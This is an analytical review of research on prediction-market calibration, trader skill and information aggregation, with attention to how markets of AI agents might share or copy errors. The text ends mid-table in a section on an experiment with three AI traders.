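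A third possible explanation is that traders care only about expected profit, so they put all their money on whichever side they think is underpriced. This can produce the bias without any mistake or love of risk. Suppose many such traders are equally rich, and their estimates of the probability of "yes" are spread evenly between 0.80 and 1.00, with a correct average of 0.90. At a price of m, the share who would buy "yes" is (1 − m)/0.20. The market balances when this share equals m, which gives a price of 0.83. By symmetry, estimates spread evenly between 0 and 0.20 give a price of 0.17 when the correct probability is 0.10.

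The economist Charles Manski showed in 2006 that, for traders of this kind, a price of p is compatible with any average belief from p² to 2p − p², as Bürgi and colleagues recount. At a price of 0.70, the average belief could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.91. The same explanation applies to AI agents with fixed budgets and an instruction to maximize profit. Kelly betting would make the price an average of beliefs, but an average is not extreme enough when traders hold separate pieces of information.

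Fees can also contribute to the longshot bias. In *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, Whelan starts from a model in which the price equals the true probability and shows that adding fees is enough to produce a form of the bias. The operator of an AI market can remove this cause by charging no fees, but Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also found longshot losses in markets with no reported fee.

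Other traders could remove the bias by buying the underpriced favourites. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that they haven't done so because Kalshi's markets were too small to interest professionals, few people knew about the pattern, and the profit wasn't worth the risk. Makers' returns averaged 2.6%, with a standard deviation of 33%. In his *Presentation on Prediction Markets and their Future*, Whelan predicted that the biases would decline. The measured bias in early 2025 was less than half that of 2024, which is some sign of a decline, though both figures are imprecise. More trading doesn't seem to be enough by itself to remove the bias, since longshots on Polymarket lost the most, 28.7%, in the contracts with the most previous trading.

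### Weather: an error that is slow to pay

Polymarket lists contracts on each day's maximum temperature in various cities, one for each narrow range. *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) studied ten cities between December 2025 and July 2026. Six hours before the day's peak temperature, contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. These favourites were overpriced, which is the reverse of the usual bias. Two days ahead, cheap contracts were also overpriced, but by less than one percentage point.

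In Le's figures for Kalshi, the slope for weather markets three to six hours before closing is 0.73, which turns a price of 85 cents into a probability of 78%, again ignoring the constant. Two exchanges with different rules and traders therefore show errors of similar size.

Qiu and Qiu tested whether anyone could profit from it. They fixed a rule using data up to May and applied it to July, betting $10 against each favourite in that price range during the last 12 hours. The rule made 184 bets and won 20.7% of them, but the winning bets paid enough to return 51% after fees, with a 95% interval from 2% to 103%. The calculation uses average prices and ignores the spread and the limited number of contracts on offer, so a real trader would have earned less, and perhaps nothing.

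Traders probably don't correct these prices because the profit is hard to detect. The figures imply that contracts cost roughly 13 cents on average and had a 21% chance of winning. The expected profit is then about 55 cents per dollar bet, with a standard deviation of about $3. A trader would need around 120 independent bets before the average profit was two standard errors above zero, and would lose about four out of five of them. Qiu and Qiu suggest that traders become too confident in the leading temperature once most of the others have dropped out, but they didn't study individual traders.

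### Personal goals: one person holds the information

On Manifold, users often open markets about themselves, such as whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared 6,150 of these with markets on outside events. Final prices were 4.4 percentage points too high in the personal markets and 0.9 points too high in the others. When the final price of a personal market was 0.50, people achieved the stated outcome only 39% of the time.

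Nearly all of these markets opened at 0.50, and the excess optimism appeared within a day of trading. During that day, other users lowered prices on outside events by 4.5 points, towards the rate at which such events usually happen, but lowered prices on people's goals by only 0.8 points. They did lower prices on outcomes the person wouldn't want, such as a relapse, and Chen and colleagues found no clear overpricing in those markets. Users may be siding with the person, or they may be taking a stated plan as evidence of success, but the data can't separate these explanations.

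The person who set the goal knows how the work is going but doesn't have to trade, and in 40% of the personal markets they never did. When they did trade, much of their useful trading came on the last day. Over the life of a market, their orders accounted for 38% of the price's movement towards the outcome, compared with 9% for the creators of markets on outside events. Strangers could in principle profit by selling every goal at a slight discount, but they would risk trading against someone who knows the answer.

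Correcting for the optimism doesn't help much either. A correction fitted to pre-2025 markets improved the Brier score of later ones by 1.5%, which might be chance. The prices' main weakness is that they don't distinguish well between people who will succeed and people who will fail, and no formula applied to the price can add that information. Engineers could have the same problem if they ask a group of agents whether one of them will finish a task. The agent doing the work may have the best evidence, so they would need a way to get it to trade early.

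### Deadlines: a correct price that answers another question

On 21 February 2026, a week before the United States struck Iran, Polymarket had contracts on whether a strike would happen by various dates. The contract for 28 February traded at 0.20, the one for 31 March at 0.63 and the one for 31 December at 0.75. Traders expected a strike within the year but not within the week, so someone who saw only the first price might have wrongly concluded that they thought any strike was unlikely.

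*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) examined 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that happened. One day before the first news report, the most heavily traded contract was priced at 0.50 or more for 56% of the events that had a contract trading. The figure was 100% for 51 central-bank rate decisions, whose dates everyone knew. The paper also treated each set of deadlines as a single forecast of the event's date, and estimated that only about one-eighth of the information in the prices concerned when an event would happen, though that share is uncertain.

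The 56% doesn't show that the prices were badly calibrated, because it counts only events that happened. If ten possible strikes are each priced at 0.20 and two occur, the prices are perfectly calibrated, even though none was above 0.50 before a strike. The error is to infer that an event likely by the deadline is likely soon.

Traders have no way to correct that misreading, since each contract's payout depends on both whether and when the event happens. They also rarely had inconsistent prices to exploit. A contract with a later deadline was more than 2 cents cheaper than one with an earlier deadline on only 0.6% of the days that Fan and colleagues examined. Some large accounts made money on timing, but adding their recent trades to current prices did not improve predictions of whether an event would happen within three days.

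A reader can recover some of the timing by using all the deadlines together. Fan and colleagues assume that between two deadlines, an event that hasn't happened yet has the same chance of happening each day. With only the three prices above, the chance of no strike is 0.80 by 28 February and 0.37 by 31 March. The chance of no strike by 7 March, which is 7 days into that 31-day gap, is therefore

0.80 × (0.37/0.80)^(7/31) ≈ 0.67

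and the chance of a strike by then is about 33%, far below the 63% on the next contract. Fan and colleagues compared the two methods as warnings of an event within seven days, counting any probability of at least 0.50 as a warning. The event followed 24% of the warnings from single contracts and 45% of those from the full set of deadlines. The full set gave fewer warnings, however, and caught 19% of the events instead of 44%.

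### What a logical inductor would do with these errors

If the weather contracts were sentences in a logical inductor's market, their prices could not stay wrong in this way forever. A fast program can bet against every favourite priced between 75 and 95 cents in the last 12 hours, so some trader on the inductor's list does. If the error persisted through an endless series of questions with prompt answers, that trader would exploit the market, and no trader on the list can exploit a logical inductor. The calibration theorem applies to weather and politics separately as well as combined, because a fast program can list the questions on either subject.

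The promise holds only in the long run, and it depends on traders being able to profit from the errors they find. On Polymarket, a trader has to notice the pattern, put up money, survive a long run of losses and find people willing to take the other side. On Manifold, a simple rule could eventually remove the average optimism about personal goals, but only the person with the goal can supply the missing facts. If the deadline contracts are priced correctly for the questions as written, traders have nothing to exploit, so readers would have to interpret even a logical inductor's prices just as carefully.

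If every agent in a market is a copy of one AI model, and that model overestimates the probability of the leading temperature, no agent will bet against that temperature. Adding an agent that trades on a fixed statistical rule might help, provided the market covers enough questions for that agent to build up money.

### Measuring and correcting an AI market's prices

An engineer who wants to treat a market's prices as probabilities should test them separately for each subject and each length of time before settlement. Distinguishing a true frequency of 70% from one of 75% at two standard errors takes about 340 independent questions at similar prices. Fitting a slope across the whole price range takes fewer questions. One question can supply prices at several times before settlement, but even a thousand trades on it share one outcome.

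Applying a correction from human markets to AI agents would be risky. Le's model predicted slopes fairly well when one combination of subject, time and trade size was missing from the data, but poorly when a whole subject was missing. If a correction for sports doesn't work for politics on the same exchange, there is little reason to expect a correction based on human traders to work for AI agents.

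The possible benefit of correcting prices also varies widely. For Kalshi's political contracts, Le attributes 0.024 of a Brier score of 0.119 to miscalibration, so a perfect correction would improve the score by about a fifth. For the other five subjects, miscalibration accounts for 0.001 or less, so a correction would gain almost nothing. Qiu and Qiu fitted a flexible correction to the weather prices and found no clear improvement on later data, because the large error affected only a small group of contracts.

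A sensible procedure is to fit the correction on older questions, test it on newer ones, and use it only if it improves the newer forecasts. The engineer would need to repeat the test after changing the underlying model, the agents' budgets or the betting instructions, since any of these could change how much prices differ from the true frequencies.

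## How traders differ, and the errors AI agents share

The accuracy of human prediction markets has two common explanations. One is that many people each know a little, their mistakes cancel out, and the price ends up close to the crowd's average opinion. The other is that most traders contribute no information, and a few well-informed ones push the price to the right level. An engineer building a market of AI agents needs many agents that make unrelated mistakes if the first explanation is right. If the second is right, a few agents may be enough, provided that one knows something the others don't and can bet enough to move the price.

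### How far a price can be from the average belief

The price alone can't settle the question, because very different groups of traders can produce the same price. Manski showed that when traders have equal budgets and care only about expected profit, a price of p is consistent with an average belief anywhere between p² and 2p − p². At a price of 0.60, 60% of such traders buy "yes" and believe the probability is at least 0.60, and the other 40% believe it is at most 0.60. The price doesn't depend on anything else about their beliefs.

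The average belief is lowest if the first group puts the probability at 0.60 and the second is certain the event won't happen, which gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36. It is highest if the first group is certain the event will happen and the second puts the probability at 0.60, which gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84.

With unequal budgets, even these limits no longer hold. If one trader holds 60% of the money and believes the event has a probability of 0.60, while 99 others share the rest and are certain it won't happen, the price is still 0.60 but the average belief is 0.006.

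These are extreme cases. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) cites theoretical work in which the price stays close to the average belief when traders are well informed, have limited funds and dislike risk. But researchers have to look at individual accounts to find out whose beliefs a real price reflects.

### Skill and luck on Polymarket

A public blockchain records every Polymarket trade, so researchers can follow each account. The working paper *Prediction Market Accuracy* (Gomez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung, April 2026) covers 1.72 million accounts that traded $13.76 billion between 2023 and 2025.

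Profit is a poor measure of skill, because someone who wins one large bet on a long shot can look like an expert. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes a test meant to separate skill from luck. For each account, the researchers kept the event, contract, size, price and time of every trade, but chose at random whether the account had bought or sold. They flipped all of an account's trades on one event together, since buying "Trump wins" and selling "Harris wins" amount to the same bet. They repeated this 10,000 times to see what the account might have earned by guessing, and classed it as skilled if its real profit beat at least 95% of the simulated ones.

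By this test, 54,477 accounts, or 3.14%, were skilled. Another 29.0% made money, but no more than luck could explain, and about 68% lost money. Skilled accounts and market makers together took just over 30% of all gains, while the lucky winners took about 69%. The Jerusalem Post reports that only 12% of the biggest winners beat their simulations, and that about 60% of the lucky winners lost money on a separate set of events.

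The skilled accounts' trades predicted both the next price change and the final outcome. Prices were also closer to the outcome when skilled traders did more of the trading. This is the main evidence for the informed-minority explanation.

Some of the 54,477 accounts that make up the 3.14% must have passed by luck. At this threshold, about one in twenty accounts with no skill will pass if they have traded in enough events.

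Persistent success is better evidence of skill. Gomez-Cram and colleagues classified accounts on one set of events and tested them again on another. Of the accounts that looked skilled on the first set, 44% also looked skilled on the second, compared with about 10% for mutual-fund managers and about 5% expected from luck alone. The researchers divided the events at random, so both sets came from the same years. The result therefore shows that some traders were consistently good in that period, but not that they would stay good as conditions changed.

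Fan and colleagues ran a similar test on Polymarket's geopolitical contracts, dividing the events by date into an earlier and a later half. They also split profits into those from betting on whether an event would happen and those from betting on when. Of the accounts that looked skilled at timing in the earlier half, 22.5% also looked skilled at it in the later half, compared with 9.0% of other accounts. For betting on whether, the figures were 12.7% and 6.4%. After allowing for luck, they estimated that 1.4% to 3.8% of the accounts they tested had real skill at timing, and that almost none had real skill at judging whether an event would happen. The estimates were higher for the most active accounts.

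So the evidence for a skilled minority is good across Polymarket as a whole but much weaker on geopolitics. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) also found that profits persisted only modestly from month to month, and warned that even this persistence may be explained by how accounts entered the sample.

### What the winners are good at

Traders can pass the skill test for many different reasons. Nechepurenko, who has developed a separate measure of leaked information, points out that the skill test would pick out a sports bettor who reacts quickly to injury news, a weather modeller, and an official with access to secrets. Sports and politics each make up just over a third of the trading volume in the study, and crypto nearly a fifth. Someone with a good record in one of these subjects may know nothing about the others.

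This is a problem for AI markets in which agents keep their winnings from one question to the next. An agent that won a lot on sports questions will have a large influence on the price of an election contract, whether or not it forecasts elections well. The engineer could reduce that influence by giving each agent a separate budget for each subject, although each budget would then reflect fewer settled questions.

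Some traders also profit without forecasting well. For example, a trader who keeps buying at 48 cents and selling at 52 makes money without any opinion about the event. Akey and colleagues found that 1% of Polymarket's profitable users took 76.5% of the profits, and that successful traders tended to post offers and wait for others to accept them. Joshua Della Vedova found that ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders were right about half the time and earned $133 million, according to the study abstract in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*

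Agents in an AI market that uses the LMSR can't profit this way, because they trade only with the program and can't post offers. Their wealth should therefore track the accuracy of their forecasts more closely than traders' wealth does on Polymarket, though it will still depend on when and how much they bet.

### Suspected insiders

Gomez-Cram and colleagues used a separate screen to look for people with inside information. It selected accounts that were opened within seven days before an event, used only for that event, and abandoned after the contract settled. Each account also had to trade at least $1,000 and make at least $1,000 in profit. The 1,950 accounts that met these criteria made an average profit of about $15,000 and a median profit of about $2,760.

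These accounts' trades strongly predicted how events turned out, but this is weak evidence that the traders knew the outcomes in advance, because the screen keeps only accounts that made money. If 4,000 newcomers bet at random on one event and the researchers keep the 2,000 who won, those 2,000 will appear to have known the answer. The accounts' trades predicted the next price change much less strongly and did not significantly reduce the error in prices. Nechepurenko also lists innocent explanations, such as new users joining for one famous event or experienced traders opening a new account for privacy.

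In April 2026, American prosecutors charged an Army master sergeant with making about $410,000 on Polymarket by using classified information about the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Gomez-Cram and colleagues had applied their skill test to three accounts that profited from the same operation. It classed all three as lucky, since nobody can identify skill from a single bet.

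A trader with decisive information may therefore have no track record. On Polymarket, such a person can still move the price by betting their own money, but an AI agent with an invented budget can't. If agents have to earn their influence, an agent that has the key document for one question will have little effect on that question's price, unless the engineer knows in advance to give it more money.

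### Why the losers matter

Removing the unskilled majority would not make a market work better. Gomez-Cram writes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that most traders don't make prices more accurate, but their losses fund the informed minority. Without those losses, skilled traders would have less reason to collect information or trade on it.

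*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) cites a 1982 theorem that rational traders who start with the same beliefs won't trade with one another, even if they later receive different information. Anyone offered a bet by such a trader would reason that the trader must know something they don't, and decline. Real markets avoid this partly because they contain noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to information and on average lose money to people who have it.

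A group of careful AI agents might have no noise traders. The operator of an automated market maker can take their place by accepting a limited loss to pay the agents that are right. So an engineer doesn't need to add foolish agents, but this subsidy can only reward information that some agent has.

### Young men and accurate election prices

Before the 2024 American presidential election, critics said that prediction markets favoured Donald Trump because their traders were mostly young men. Crane and Strumpf tested this using anonymous records, supplied by the exchange Kalshi, of every trader in its election markets. The critics were right about who the traders were, since about 86% were male and just over half were under 30.

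But most of the traders' money came from places that opposed Trump. Their home areas, weighted by trading volume, voted 28% Republican, yet 60% of the money went on Republican positions. The table divides the traders by how often they traded.

| Trades made | Share of traders | Share of volume | Money on Trump in the main contracts | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 27% | −55.9% |
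| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 56% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 59% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | 68% | −1.6% |
| Over 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | 64% | +1.5% |

Among people who made ten trades or fewer, those from an area that was 10 percentage points more Republican put about 5 percentage points more of their money on Republican positions. Among those who made more than 100 trades, the difference was 0.8 points and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Crane and Strumpf conclude that the price was accurate because the traders who moved it wanted to make money. A Harris supporter who expected Trump to win could profit by buying Trump contracts.

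This explanation is incomplete because about 92% of the most active group's volume came from traders who held substantial positions on both sides of the election. Many were presumably market makers, so their holdings reflect which contracts others wanted to sell them, not what they believed. Among traders with more than 100 trades who mostly took one side, local politics still had a modest effect. The data therefore show that partisan feeling didn't control the price, but they don't show which traders supplied the information in it. Some of that information may have come from Polymarket, whose prices anyone on Kalshi could see.

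### Markets against poll-based models

Crane and Strumpf also compared the markets with forecasting models based on polls. The table gives average daily Brier scores over the last month of the campaign, or over the last six days for House districts.

| Forecaster | Presidency | 7 battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
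| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin model | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| The Economist model | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |
| FiveThirtyEight model | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |

The first column is much weaker evidence than it looks, because all 30 days depend on one result. A forecaster who gave Trump a 57% chance every day would have scored 0.185, and one who said 50% would have scored 0.250. If Trump had lost, the order would have reversed. The battleground states add little, since Trump won all seven. The Senate races are more varied, but the gap between Kalshi and FiveThirtyEight in those races was only 0.004.

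The best evidence that traders' politics don't bias prices comes from looking at many elections together. Crane and Strumpf cite work by Eric Zitzewitz, who studied prices from 1880 to 2025 and found no sign that left-leaning or right-leaning candidates were overpriced.

In the House districts, the polling model clearly did better than Kalshi. These contracts attracted only $236,000 in total, compared with $10 million for the Senate races. Crane and Strumpf suggest that skilled traders had no reason to take part with so little money in the market, though they say the sample is too small to rule out the possibility that Kalshi just had a bad week.

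PredictIt limits each trader to $850 per contract. That prevents a few active traders from outweighing everyone else, so the price should depend more on what the typical user believes. In 2016, registered Republicans on the site put 58% of their shares on Trump, while registered Democrats put 36%, although only 239 traders had a known affiliation with either party. In the last month of the 2024 campaign, Trump's chance of winning averaged 53% on PredictIt, compared with about 50% in the polling models and 57% to 60% on the exchanges without a cap.

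This fits the informed-minority explanation, but the 2024 comparison again depends on one election, and PredictIt also charged high fees. An operator who resets AI agents to equal budgets after each question imposes a similar limit, even on an agent much better than the others.

### How many independent forecasters a group is worth

Evidence from human markets suggests that a market can work with very few informed traders, as long as they know things the other traders don't. Copies of one AI model may not differ enough in what they know.

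Begin and colleagues measured this in their LMSR market. Most of their agents were copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Each question came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and offered one correct and one wrong answer. The researchers recorded which of 50 questions each agent got wrong, then calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair of agents. A correlation of 1 means two agents fail on exactly the same questions, and 0 means their failures are unrelated. Honest agents had an average correlation of 0.70 in experiments that also included hostile agents.

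They turned this into an effective number of forecasters, which is the number of independent forecasters that would be worth as much as the group. Suppose each of N agents makes errors with variance v, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is r. The average of their errors then has a variance of

v · (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

The average error of M independent forecasters has a variance of v/M. The two are equal when

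M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

With ten agents and r = 0.70, M is 10/7.3, or about 1.4. As N grows, M approaches 1/r, so even a million agents would be equivalent to only about 1.43 independent ones.

| Error correlation | 3 agents | 10 agents | 40 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 0.30 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.40 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

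The results agreed with the formula. A single agent answered 70.2% of the questions correctly, and markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents answered 67.6%, 68.0%, 66.0% and 69.6% correctly. Adding agents brought no clear improvement, but the margins of error, up to six points, are too wide to conclude that the market made the answers worse.

Suppose, for example, that a model always answers 58 out of 100 questions correctly, always answers 18 incorrectly, and guesses on the other 24 with an even chance of being right. One copy will score 70% on average, and the correlation between two copies' errors will be about 0.71. A majority vote among a thousand copies will also score about 70%, because every copy gets the same 18 questions wrong and the vote still has only an even chance on each of the 24 guesses. A market can't do better either, since no copy has information about which questions belong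 to which group.

### Preference training and consistency

Developers usually train a model first to predict text and then to imitate good answers. In preference training, they then show it pairs of answers and train it towards the one that people, or another model, preferred. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after preference training.

In Tulu 3, a family of open models, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter version. It rose more in a different pair of models, from 0.18 to 0.64, but the earlier version in that pair was right only 54% of the time, and a model that is mostly guessing will make unrelated errors.

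This is good evidence that preference training makes copies of a model more alike, but it doesn't follow that a group of copies becomes less accurate. By the formula, ten copies of the large Tulu model were equivalent to 1.9 independent forecasters before the training and 1.3 afterwards, but the model's accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.1% in the same step.

The same trade-off appeared when Begin and colleagues changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.5 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.21 and raised the effective number from 1.2 to 3.4. But accuracy fell from 71.2% to 61.9%. An engineer who aimed only for a high effective number could easily end up with a worse market.

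### Mixing models and roles

Using different models is a better way to reduce shared errors. Copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68 across four small model families, while agents from different families had a correlation of 0.40. For a group of ten agents, this lower correlation raises the effective number of independent agents from 1.4 to 2.2.

But the figure of 2.2 applies only if all ten agents run different models. In a market with five copies of each of two models, nearly half of the pairs share a model. Based on the measured figures for Llama and Qwen and the average correlation between families, the overall correlation would be about 0.49 and the effective number about 1.9. Begin and colleagues' estimate of about 2.3 for mixing these two models therefore seems too high. They don't report how accurate the mixed market was.

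Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2% with roles and 70.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Roles are free to add, so they are worth trying, but they don't give an agent any new facts.

These results have several limits. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, and most had about 8 billion. A test of common misconceptions is likely to find errors that many models learned from the same human writing. The agents followed a fixed betting rule and nearly always stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1.0, so they couldn't express doubt by betting less. The formula, which Begin and colleagues borrowed from survey research, describes a plain average of errors. Nobody has derived it for LMSR prices, where a single rich or confident agent can outweigh several others.

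### Shared errors in larger models

Larger models show the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, with an average of 0.77. For people, the paper gives a typical error correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, based on earlier research. By the formula, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlations between the models hardly changed when the analysis excluded questions whose answers the models might have seen in training.

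For forecasts, though, a high correlation between errors isn't always a fault. Suppose two forecasters both correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads. Their errors are identical, so the correlation is 1, but neither has made a mistake. The better two forecasters are, the more of their remaining error comes from events nobody could have predicted, and they have that part in common. Some of the gap between people and AI models may therefore come from individual people making noisier forecasts.

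This may also help explain why stronger models tend to make more similar errors, a pattern that *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports from earlier studies. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) similarly found that the strongest standard models gave very similar forecasts on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025. Grok 4 and a model specially trained for forecasting differed more from the rest.

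That paper relies on a standard result about averages, which shows when such differences help. For the Brier score,

error of the average = average error of the members − variance of their forecasts

Suppose two agents give an event chances of 0.9 and 0.5, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Their average forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09, which is 0.13 minus the variance of their forecasts, 0.04. Adding an agent that disagrees with the others helps only if the extra variance is larger than any increase in the agents' average error.

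Factual questions give clearer evidence of shared mistakes because the right answer is available in principle. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but it is doubtful that this shows the group knew nearly every answer, as the paper infers. If the questions had four options, 15 random guessers would include a correct answer 98.7% of the time.

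A market could in principle do better than a vote here by moving money to the best model over many questions. It would then rely on one informed trader, much as the election evidence suggests markets can rely on an informed minority. But the other agents would still push the price towards their shared mistake until the best model had won enough to outweigh them. Giving agents different documents, tools or data probably creates useful differences more directly than giving them different personalities.

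These measurements are already somewhat old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the correlations may be different for the models of late 2026.

### Errors that agents copy

Agents could also share errors by copying one another. One agent might discover a way to profit without forecasting well, such as exploiting a badly worded settlement rule. If others can see what it did, they may copy it, and the operator would then pay many agents for the same trick. Using different models might not prevent this, because the agents would learn the trick from one another. Agents that see only prices have less to copy than teammates who can read one another's work, so hiding the agents' reasoning and methods until a question closes may reduce the risk. Measuring error correlations between agents that work alone can't detect the problem, since copying can begin only when agents see one another's work.

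## Whether traders can learn from one another's trades

Giving AI agents different documents or tools makes their errors less alike, but it also splits the evidence among them. A market can combine that evidence only if traders infer from price changes what the others know.

Suppose a rocket will launch on Monday if and only if it passes three checks, each with an independent, even chance of success. Three traders have each seen the result of a different check, and all three results are passes. Each trader puts the chance of a launch at 25%, because the rocket must also pass the two checks that trader hasn't seen. The mean and median of their forecasts are therefore 25%, although their combined information shows that the launch is certain. Squaring the odds, the usual correction for over-cautious averages, makes the forecast worse by lowering it to 10%.

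In an LMSR market, the first trader moves the price to 0.25. The second trader knows that anyone who had seen a failure would have pushed the price to 0, so the first check must have passed. Only one check is still in doubt, so the second trader raises the price to 0.50. By the same reasoning, the third trader infers that the other two checks passed and raises the price to almost 1.

### Contracts that can get stuck

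With some contracts, even perfect reasoners can learn nothing from each other's trades. Suppose two traders each see the toss of a different fair coin, and a contract pays 1 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. Whatever a trader sees, the other coin has an even chance of matching it, so both traders value the contract at 0.50. If the price opens there, neither has a reason to trade, so neither learns what the other saw, even though their two observations together determine the payoff.

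*Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) uses an equivalent example to introduce separable securities. A contract is non-separable if, for some shared starting beliefs, every trader would accept a single price as fair whatever they had seen, even though the contract might turn out to be worth something else. Otherwise, it is separable.

A contract that pays 0 or 1 is separable if we can assign a number to each thing each trader might see, so that the numbers for what the traders actually see add up to a positive total whenever the contract pays 1 and a negative total whenever it pays 0. For the rocket, +1 for a pass and −3 for a failure works. No assignment works for the coins. The totals for two heads and for two tails would both have to be positive, and the totals for the two mixed results would both have to be negative. But the two matching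 results together use the same four numbers as the two mixed results, so their combined totals must be equal.

Ostrovsky proved that if a contract is separable, then in every equilibrium its price converges to the value implied by all the traders' information combined. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no trader expects to gain by changing only their own. The theorem covers the LMSR, and it holds even if traders plan ahead and try to hide what they know. If a contract is not separable, then for some starting beliefs there is an equilibrium in which the price does not converge to that value.

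The beliefs of an outsider who sees only the prices must eventually settle. If they settled while the contract's value was still in doubt, separability would guarantee that some trader could keep expecting a worthwhile profit from moving the price. In equilibrium, no trader would pass up that profit forever.

Traders can sometimes learn from one another's trades even when a contract is non-separable. If each coin landed heads 60% of the time, the first trader would set a price of 0.60 after heads and 0.40 after tails, and the second trader could tell from the price how the first coin landed. The operator can also prevent a deadlock by adding a contract on whether the first coin landed heads. *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) gives an example of two contracts that are non-separable individually but separable as a pair.

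Combining information can also take time. In *Computation in a Distributed Information Market*, Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues (2004) studied n traders who each hold one yes-or-no fact. In each round, the traders simultaneously bid their honest expectations and then see the average bid. Contracts that pass the test above reach the right price within n rounds, but some need at least n/2. Ten agents with one fact each might therefore need at least five rounds, even if they all reason perfectly.

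The theorem also assumes that traders start from the same probabilities and know what the others might have seen. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) showed, in theory and in an experiment with people, that separable contracts can fail when some traders are averse to uncertain odds. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) points out that a contract can also change from separable to non-separable when the traders' private information changes. So dividing the same documents among AI agents differently might turn a contract that works into one whose price can get stuck.

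### What people manage in the laboratory

The best-known test with people is a 1988 study by the economists Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2019) explains the reasoning it required with an asset worth 50, 240 or 490, each equally likely. If the true value was 50, half of the traders learned that it wasn't 240 and the other half that it wasn't 490. Traders who had ruled out 240 would pay up to 270, and those who had ruled out 490 would pay up to 145. Anyone who had ruled out 50 would pay up to 365. If nobody will buy between 270 and 365, an alert trader can conclude that nobody has ruled out 50, so the value must be 50.

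Plott and Sunder reported that prices reflected traders' combined clues both when a single asset paid every trader the same amount and when each outcome had its own contract. Prices did not reflect the combined clues when a single asset paid different amounts to different traders.

Corgnet and colleagues repeated the two successful designs with 144 participants and four times as much data, and mostly failed to reproduce the result. On average, prices were closer to the predictions of a model in which traders learn nothing from one another. The published version, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2022), also includes a design with a contract for each outcome and equal payoffs for everyone, as in many prediction markets. Prices in that design did combine the traders' clues. This is encouraging for prediction markets, although learning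 from others' trades is fairly easy when traders who have ruled out an outcome can sell its contract directly.

Chen and Kwasnica, in *Security Design and Information Aggregation in Markets*, likewise found that people combined information significantly better with one of two contract designs than with the other. Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How Much Information Is Incorporated into Financial Asset Prices?*, estimated from 664 experimental markets that prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of traders' private information.

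A price can hold steady before traders have finished learning from one another. *Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets* (Shachat and Srinivasan, 2022) describes markets in which prices settled at a customary level uncorrelated with the asset's value.

One obstacle is that people rarely reason more than two steps about what others think. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) cites an estimate that 93% of people act rationally on their own beliefs, but only 44% also consider that others expect others to be rational, and 22% go one step further.

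### Three AI traders and four puzzles

Galanis tested whether AI agents do any better. Three agents, each with an invented budget of £1,000, traded in an LMSR market with b = 100. Three independent yes-or-no signals, each with an even chance of being yes, determined whether the contract paid. The agents knew the payoff rule and who had seen which signals, but not the values of signals they hadn't seen. One agent traded per round, in a fixed order, for three, six or nine rounds. The prompt listed how far various trades would move the price, so agents didn't have to calculate this.

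The second-to-last column of the table gives the final probability on the right answer if the last trader ignores the others' trades, and the last column gives it for the median market.

| Level | Contract pays if | Each agent sees | Actual signals | First three prices with perfect reasoning | Own signals only | Median result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
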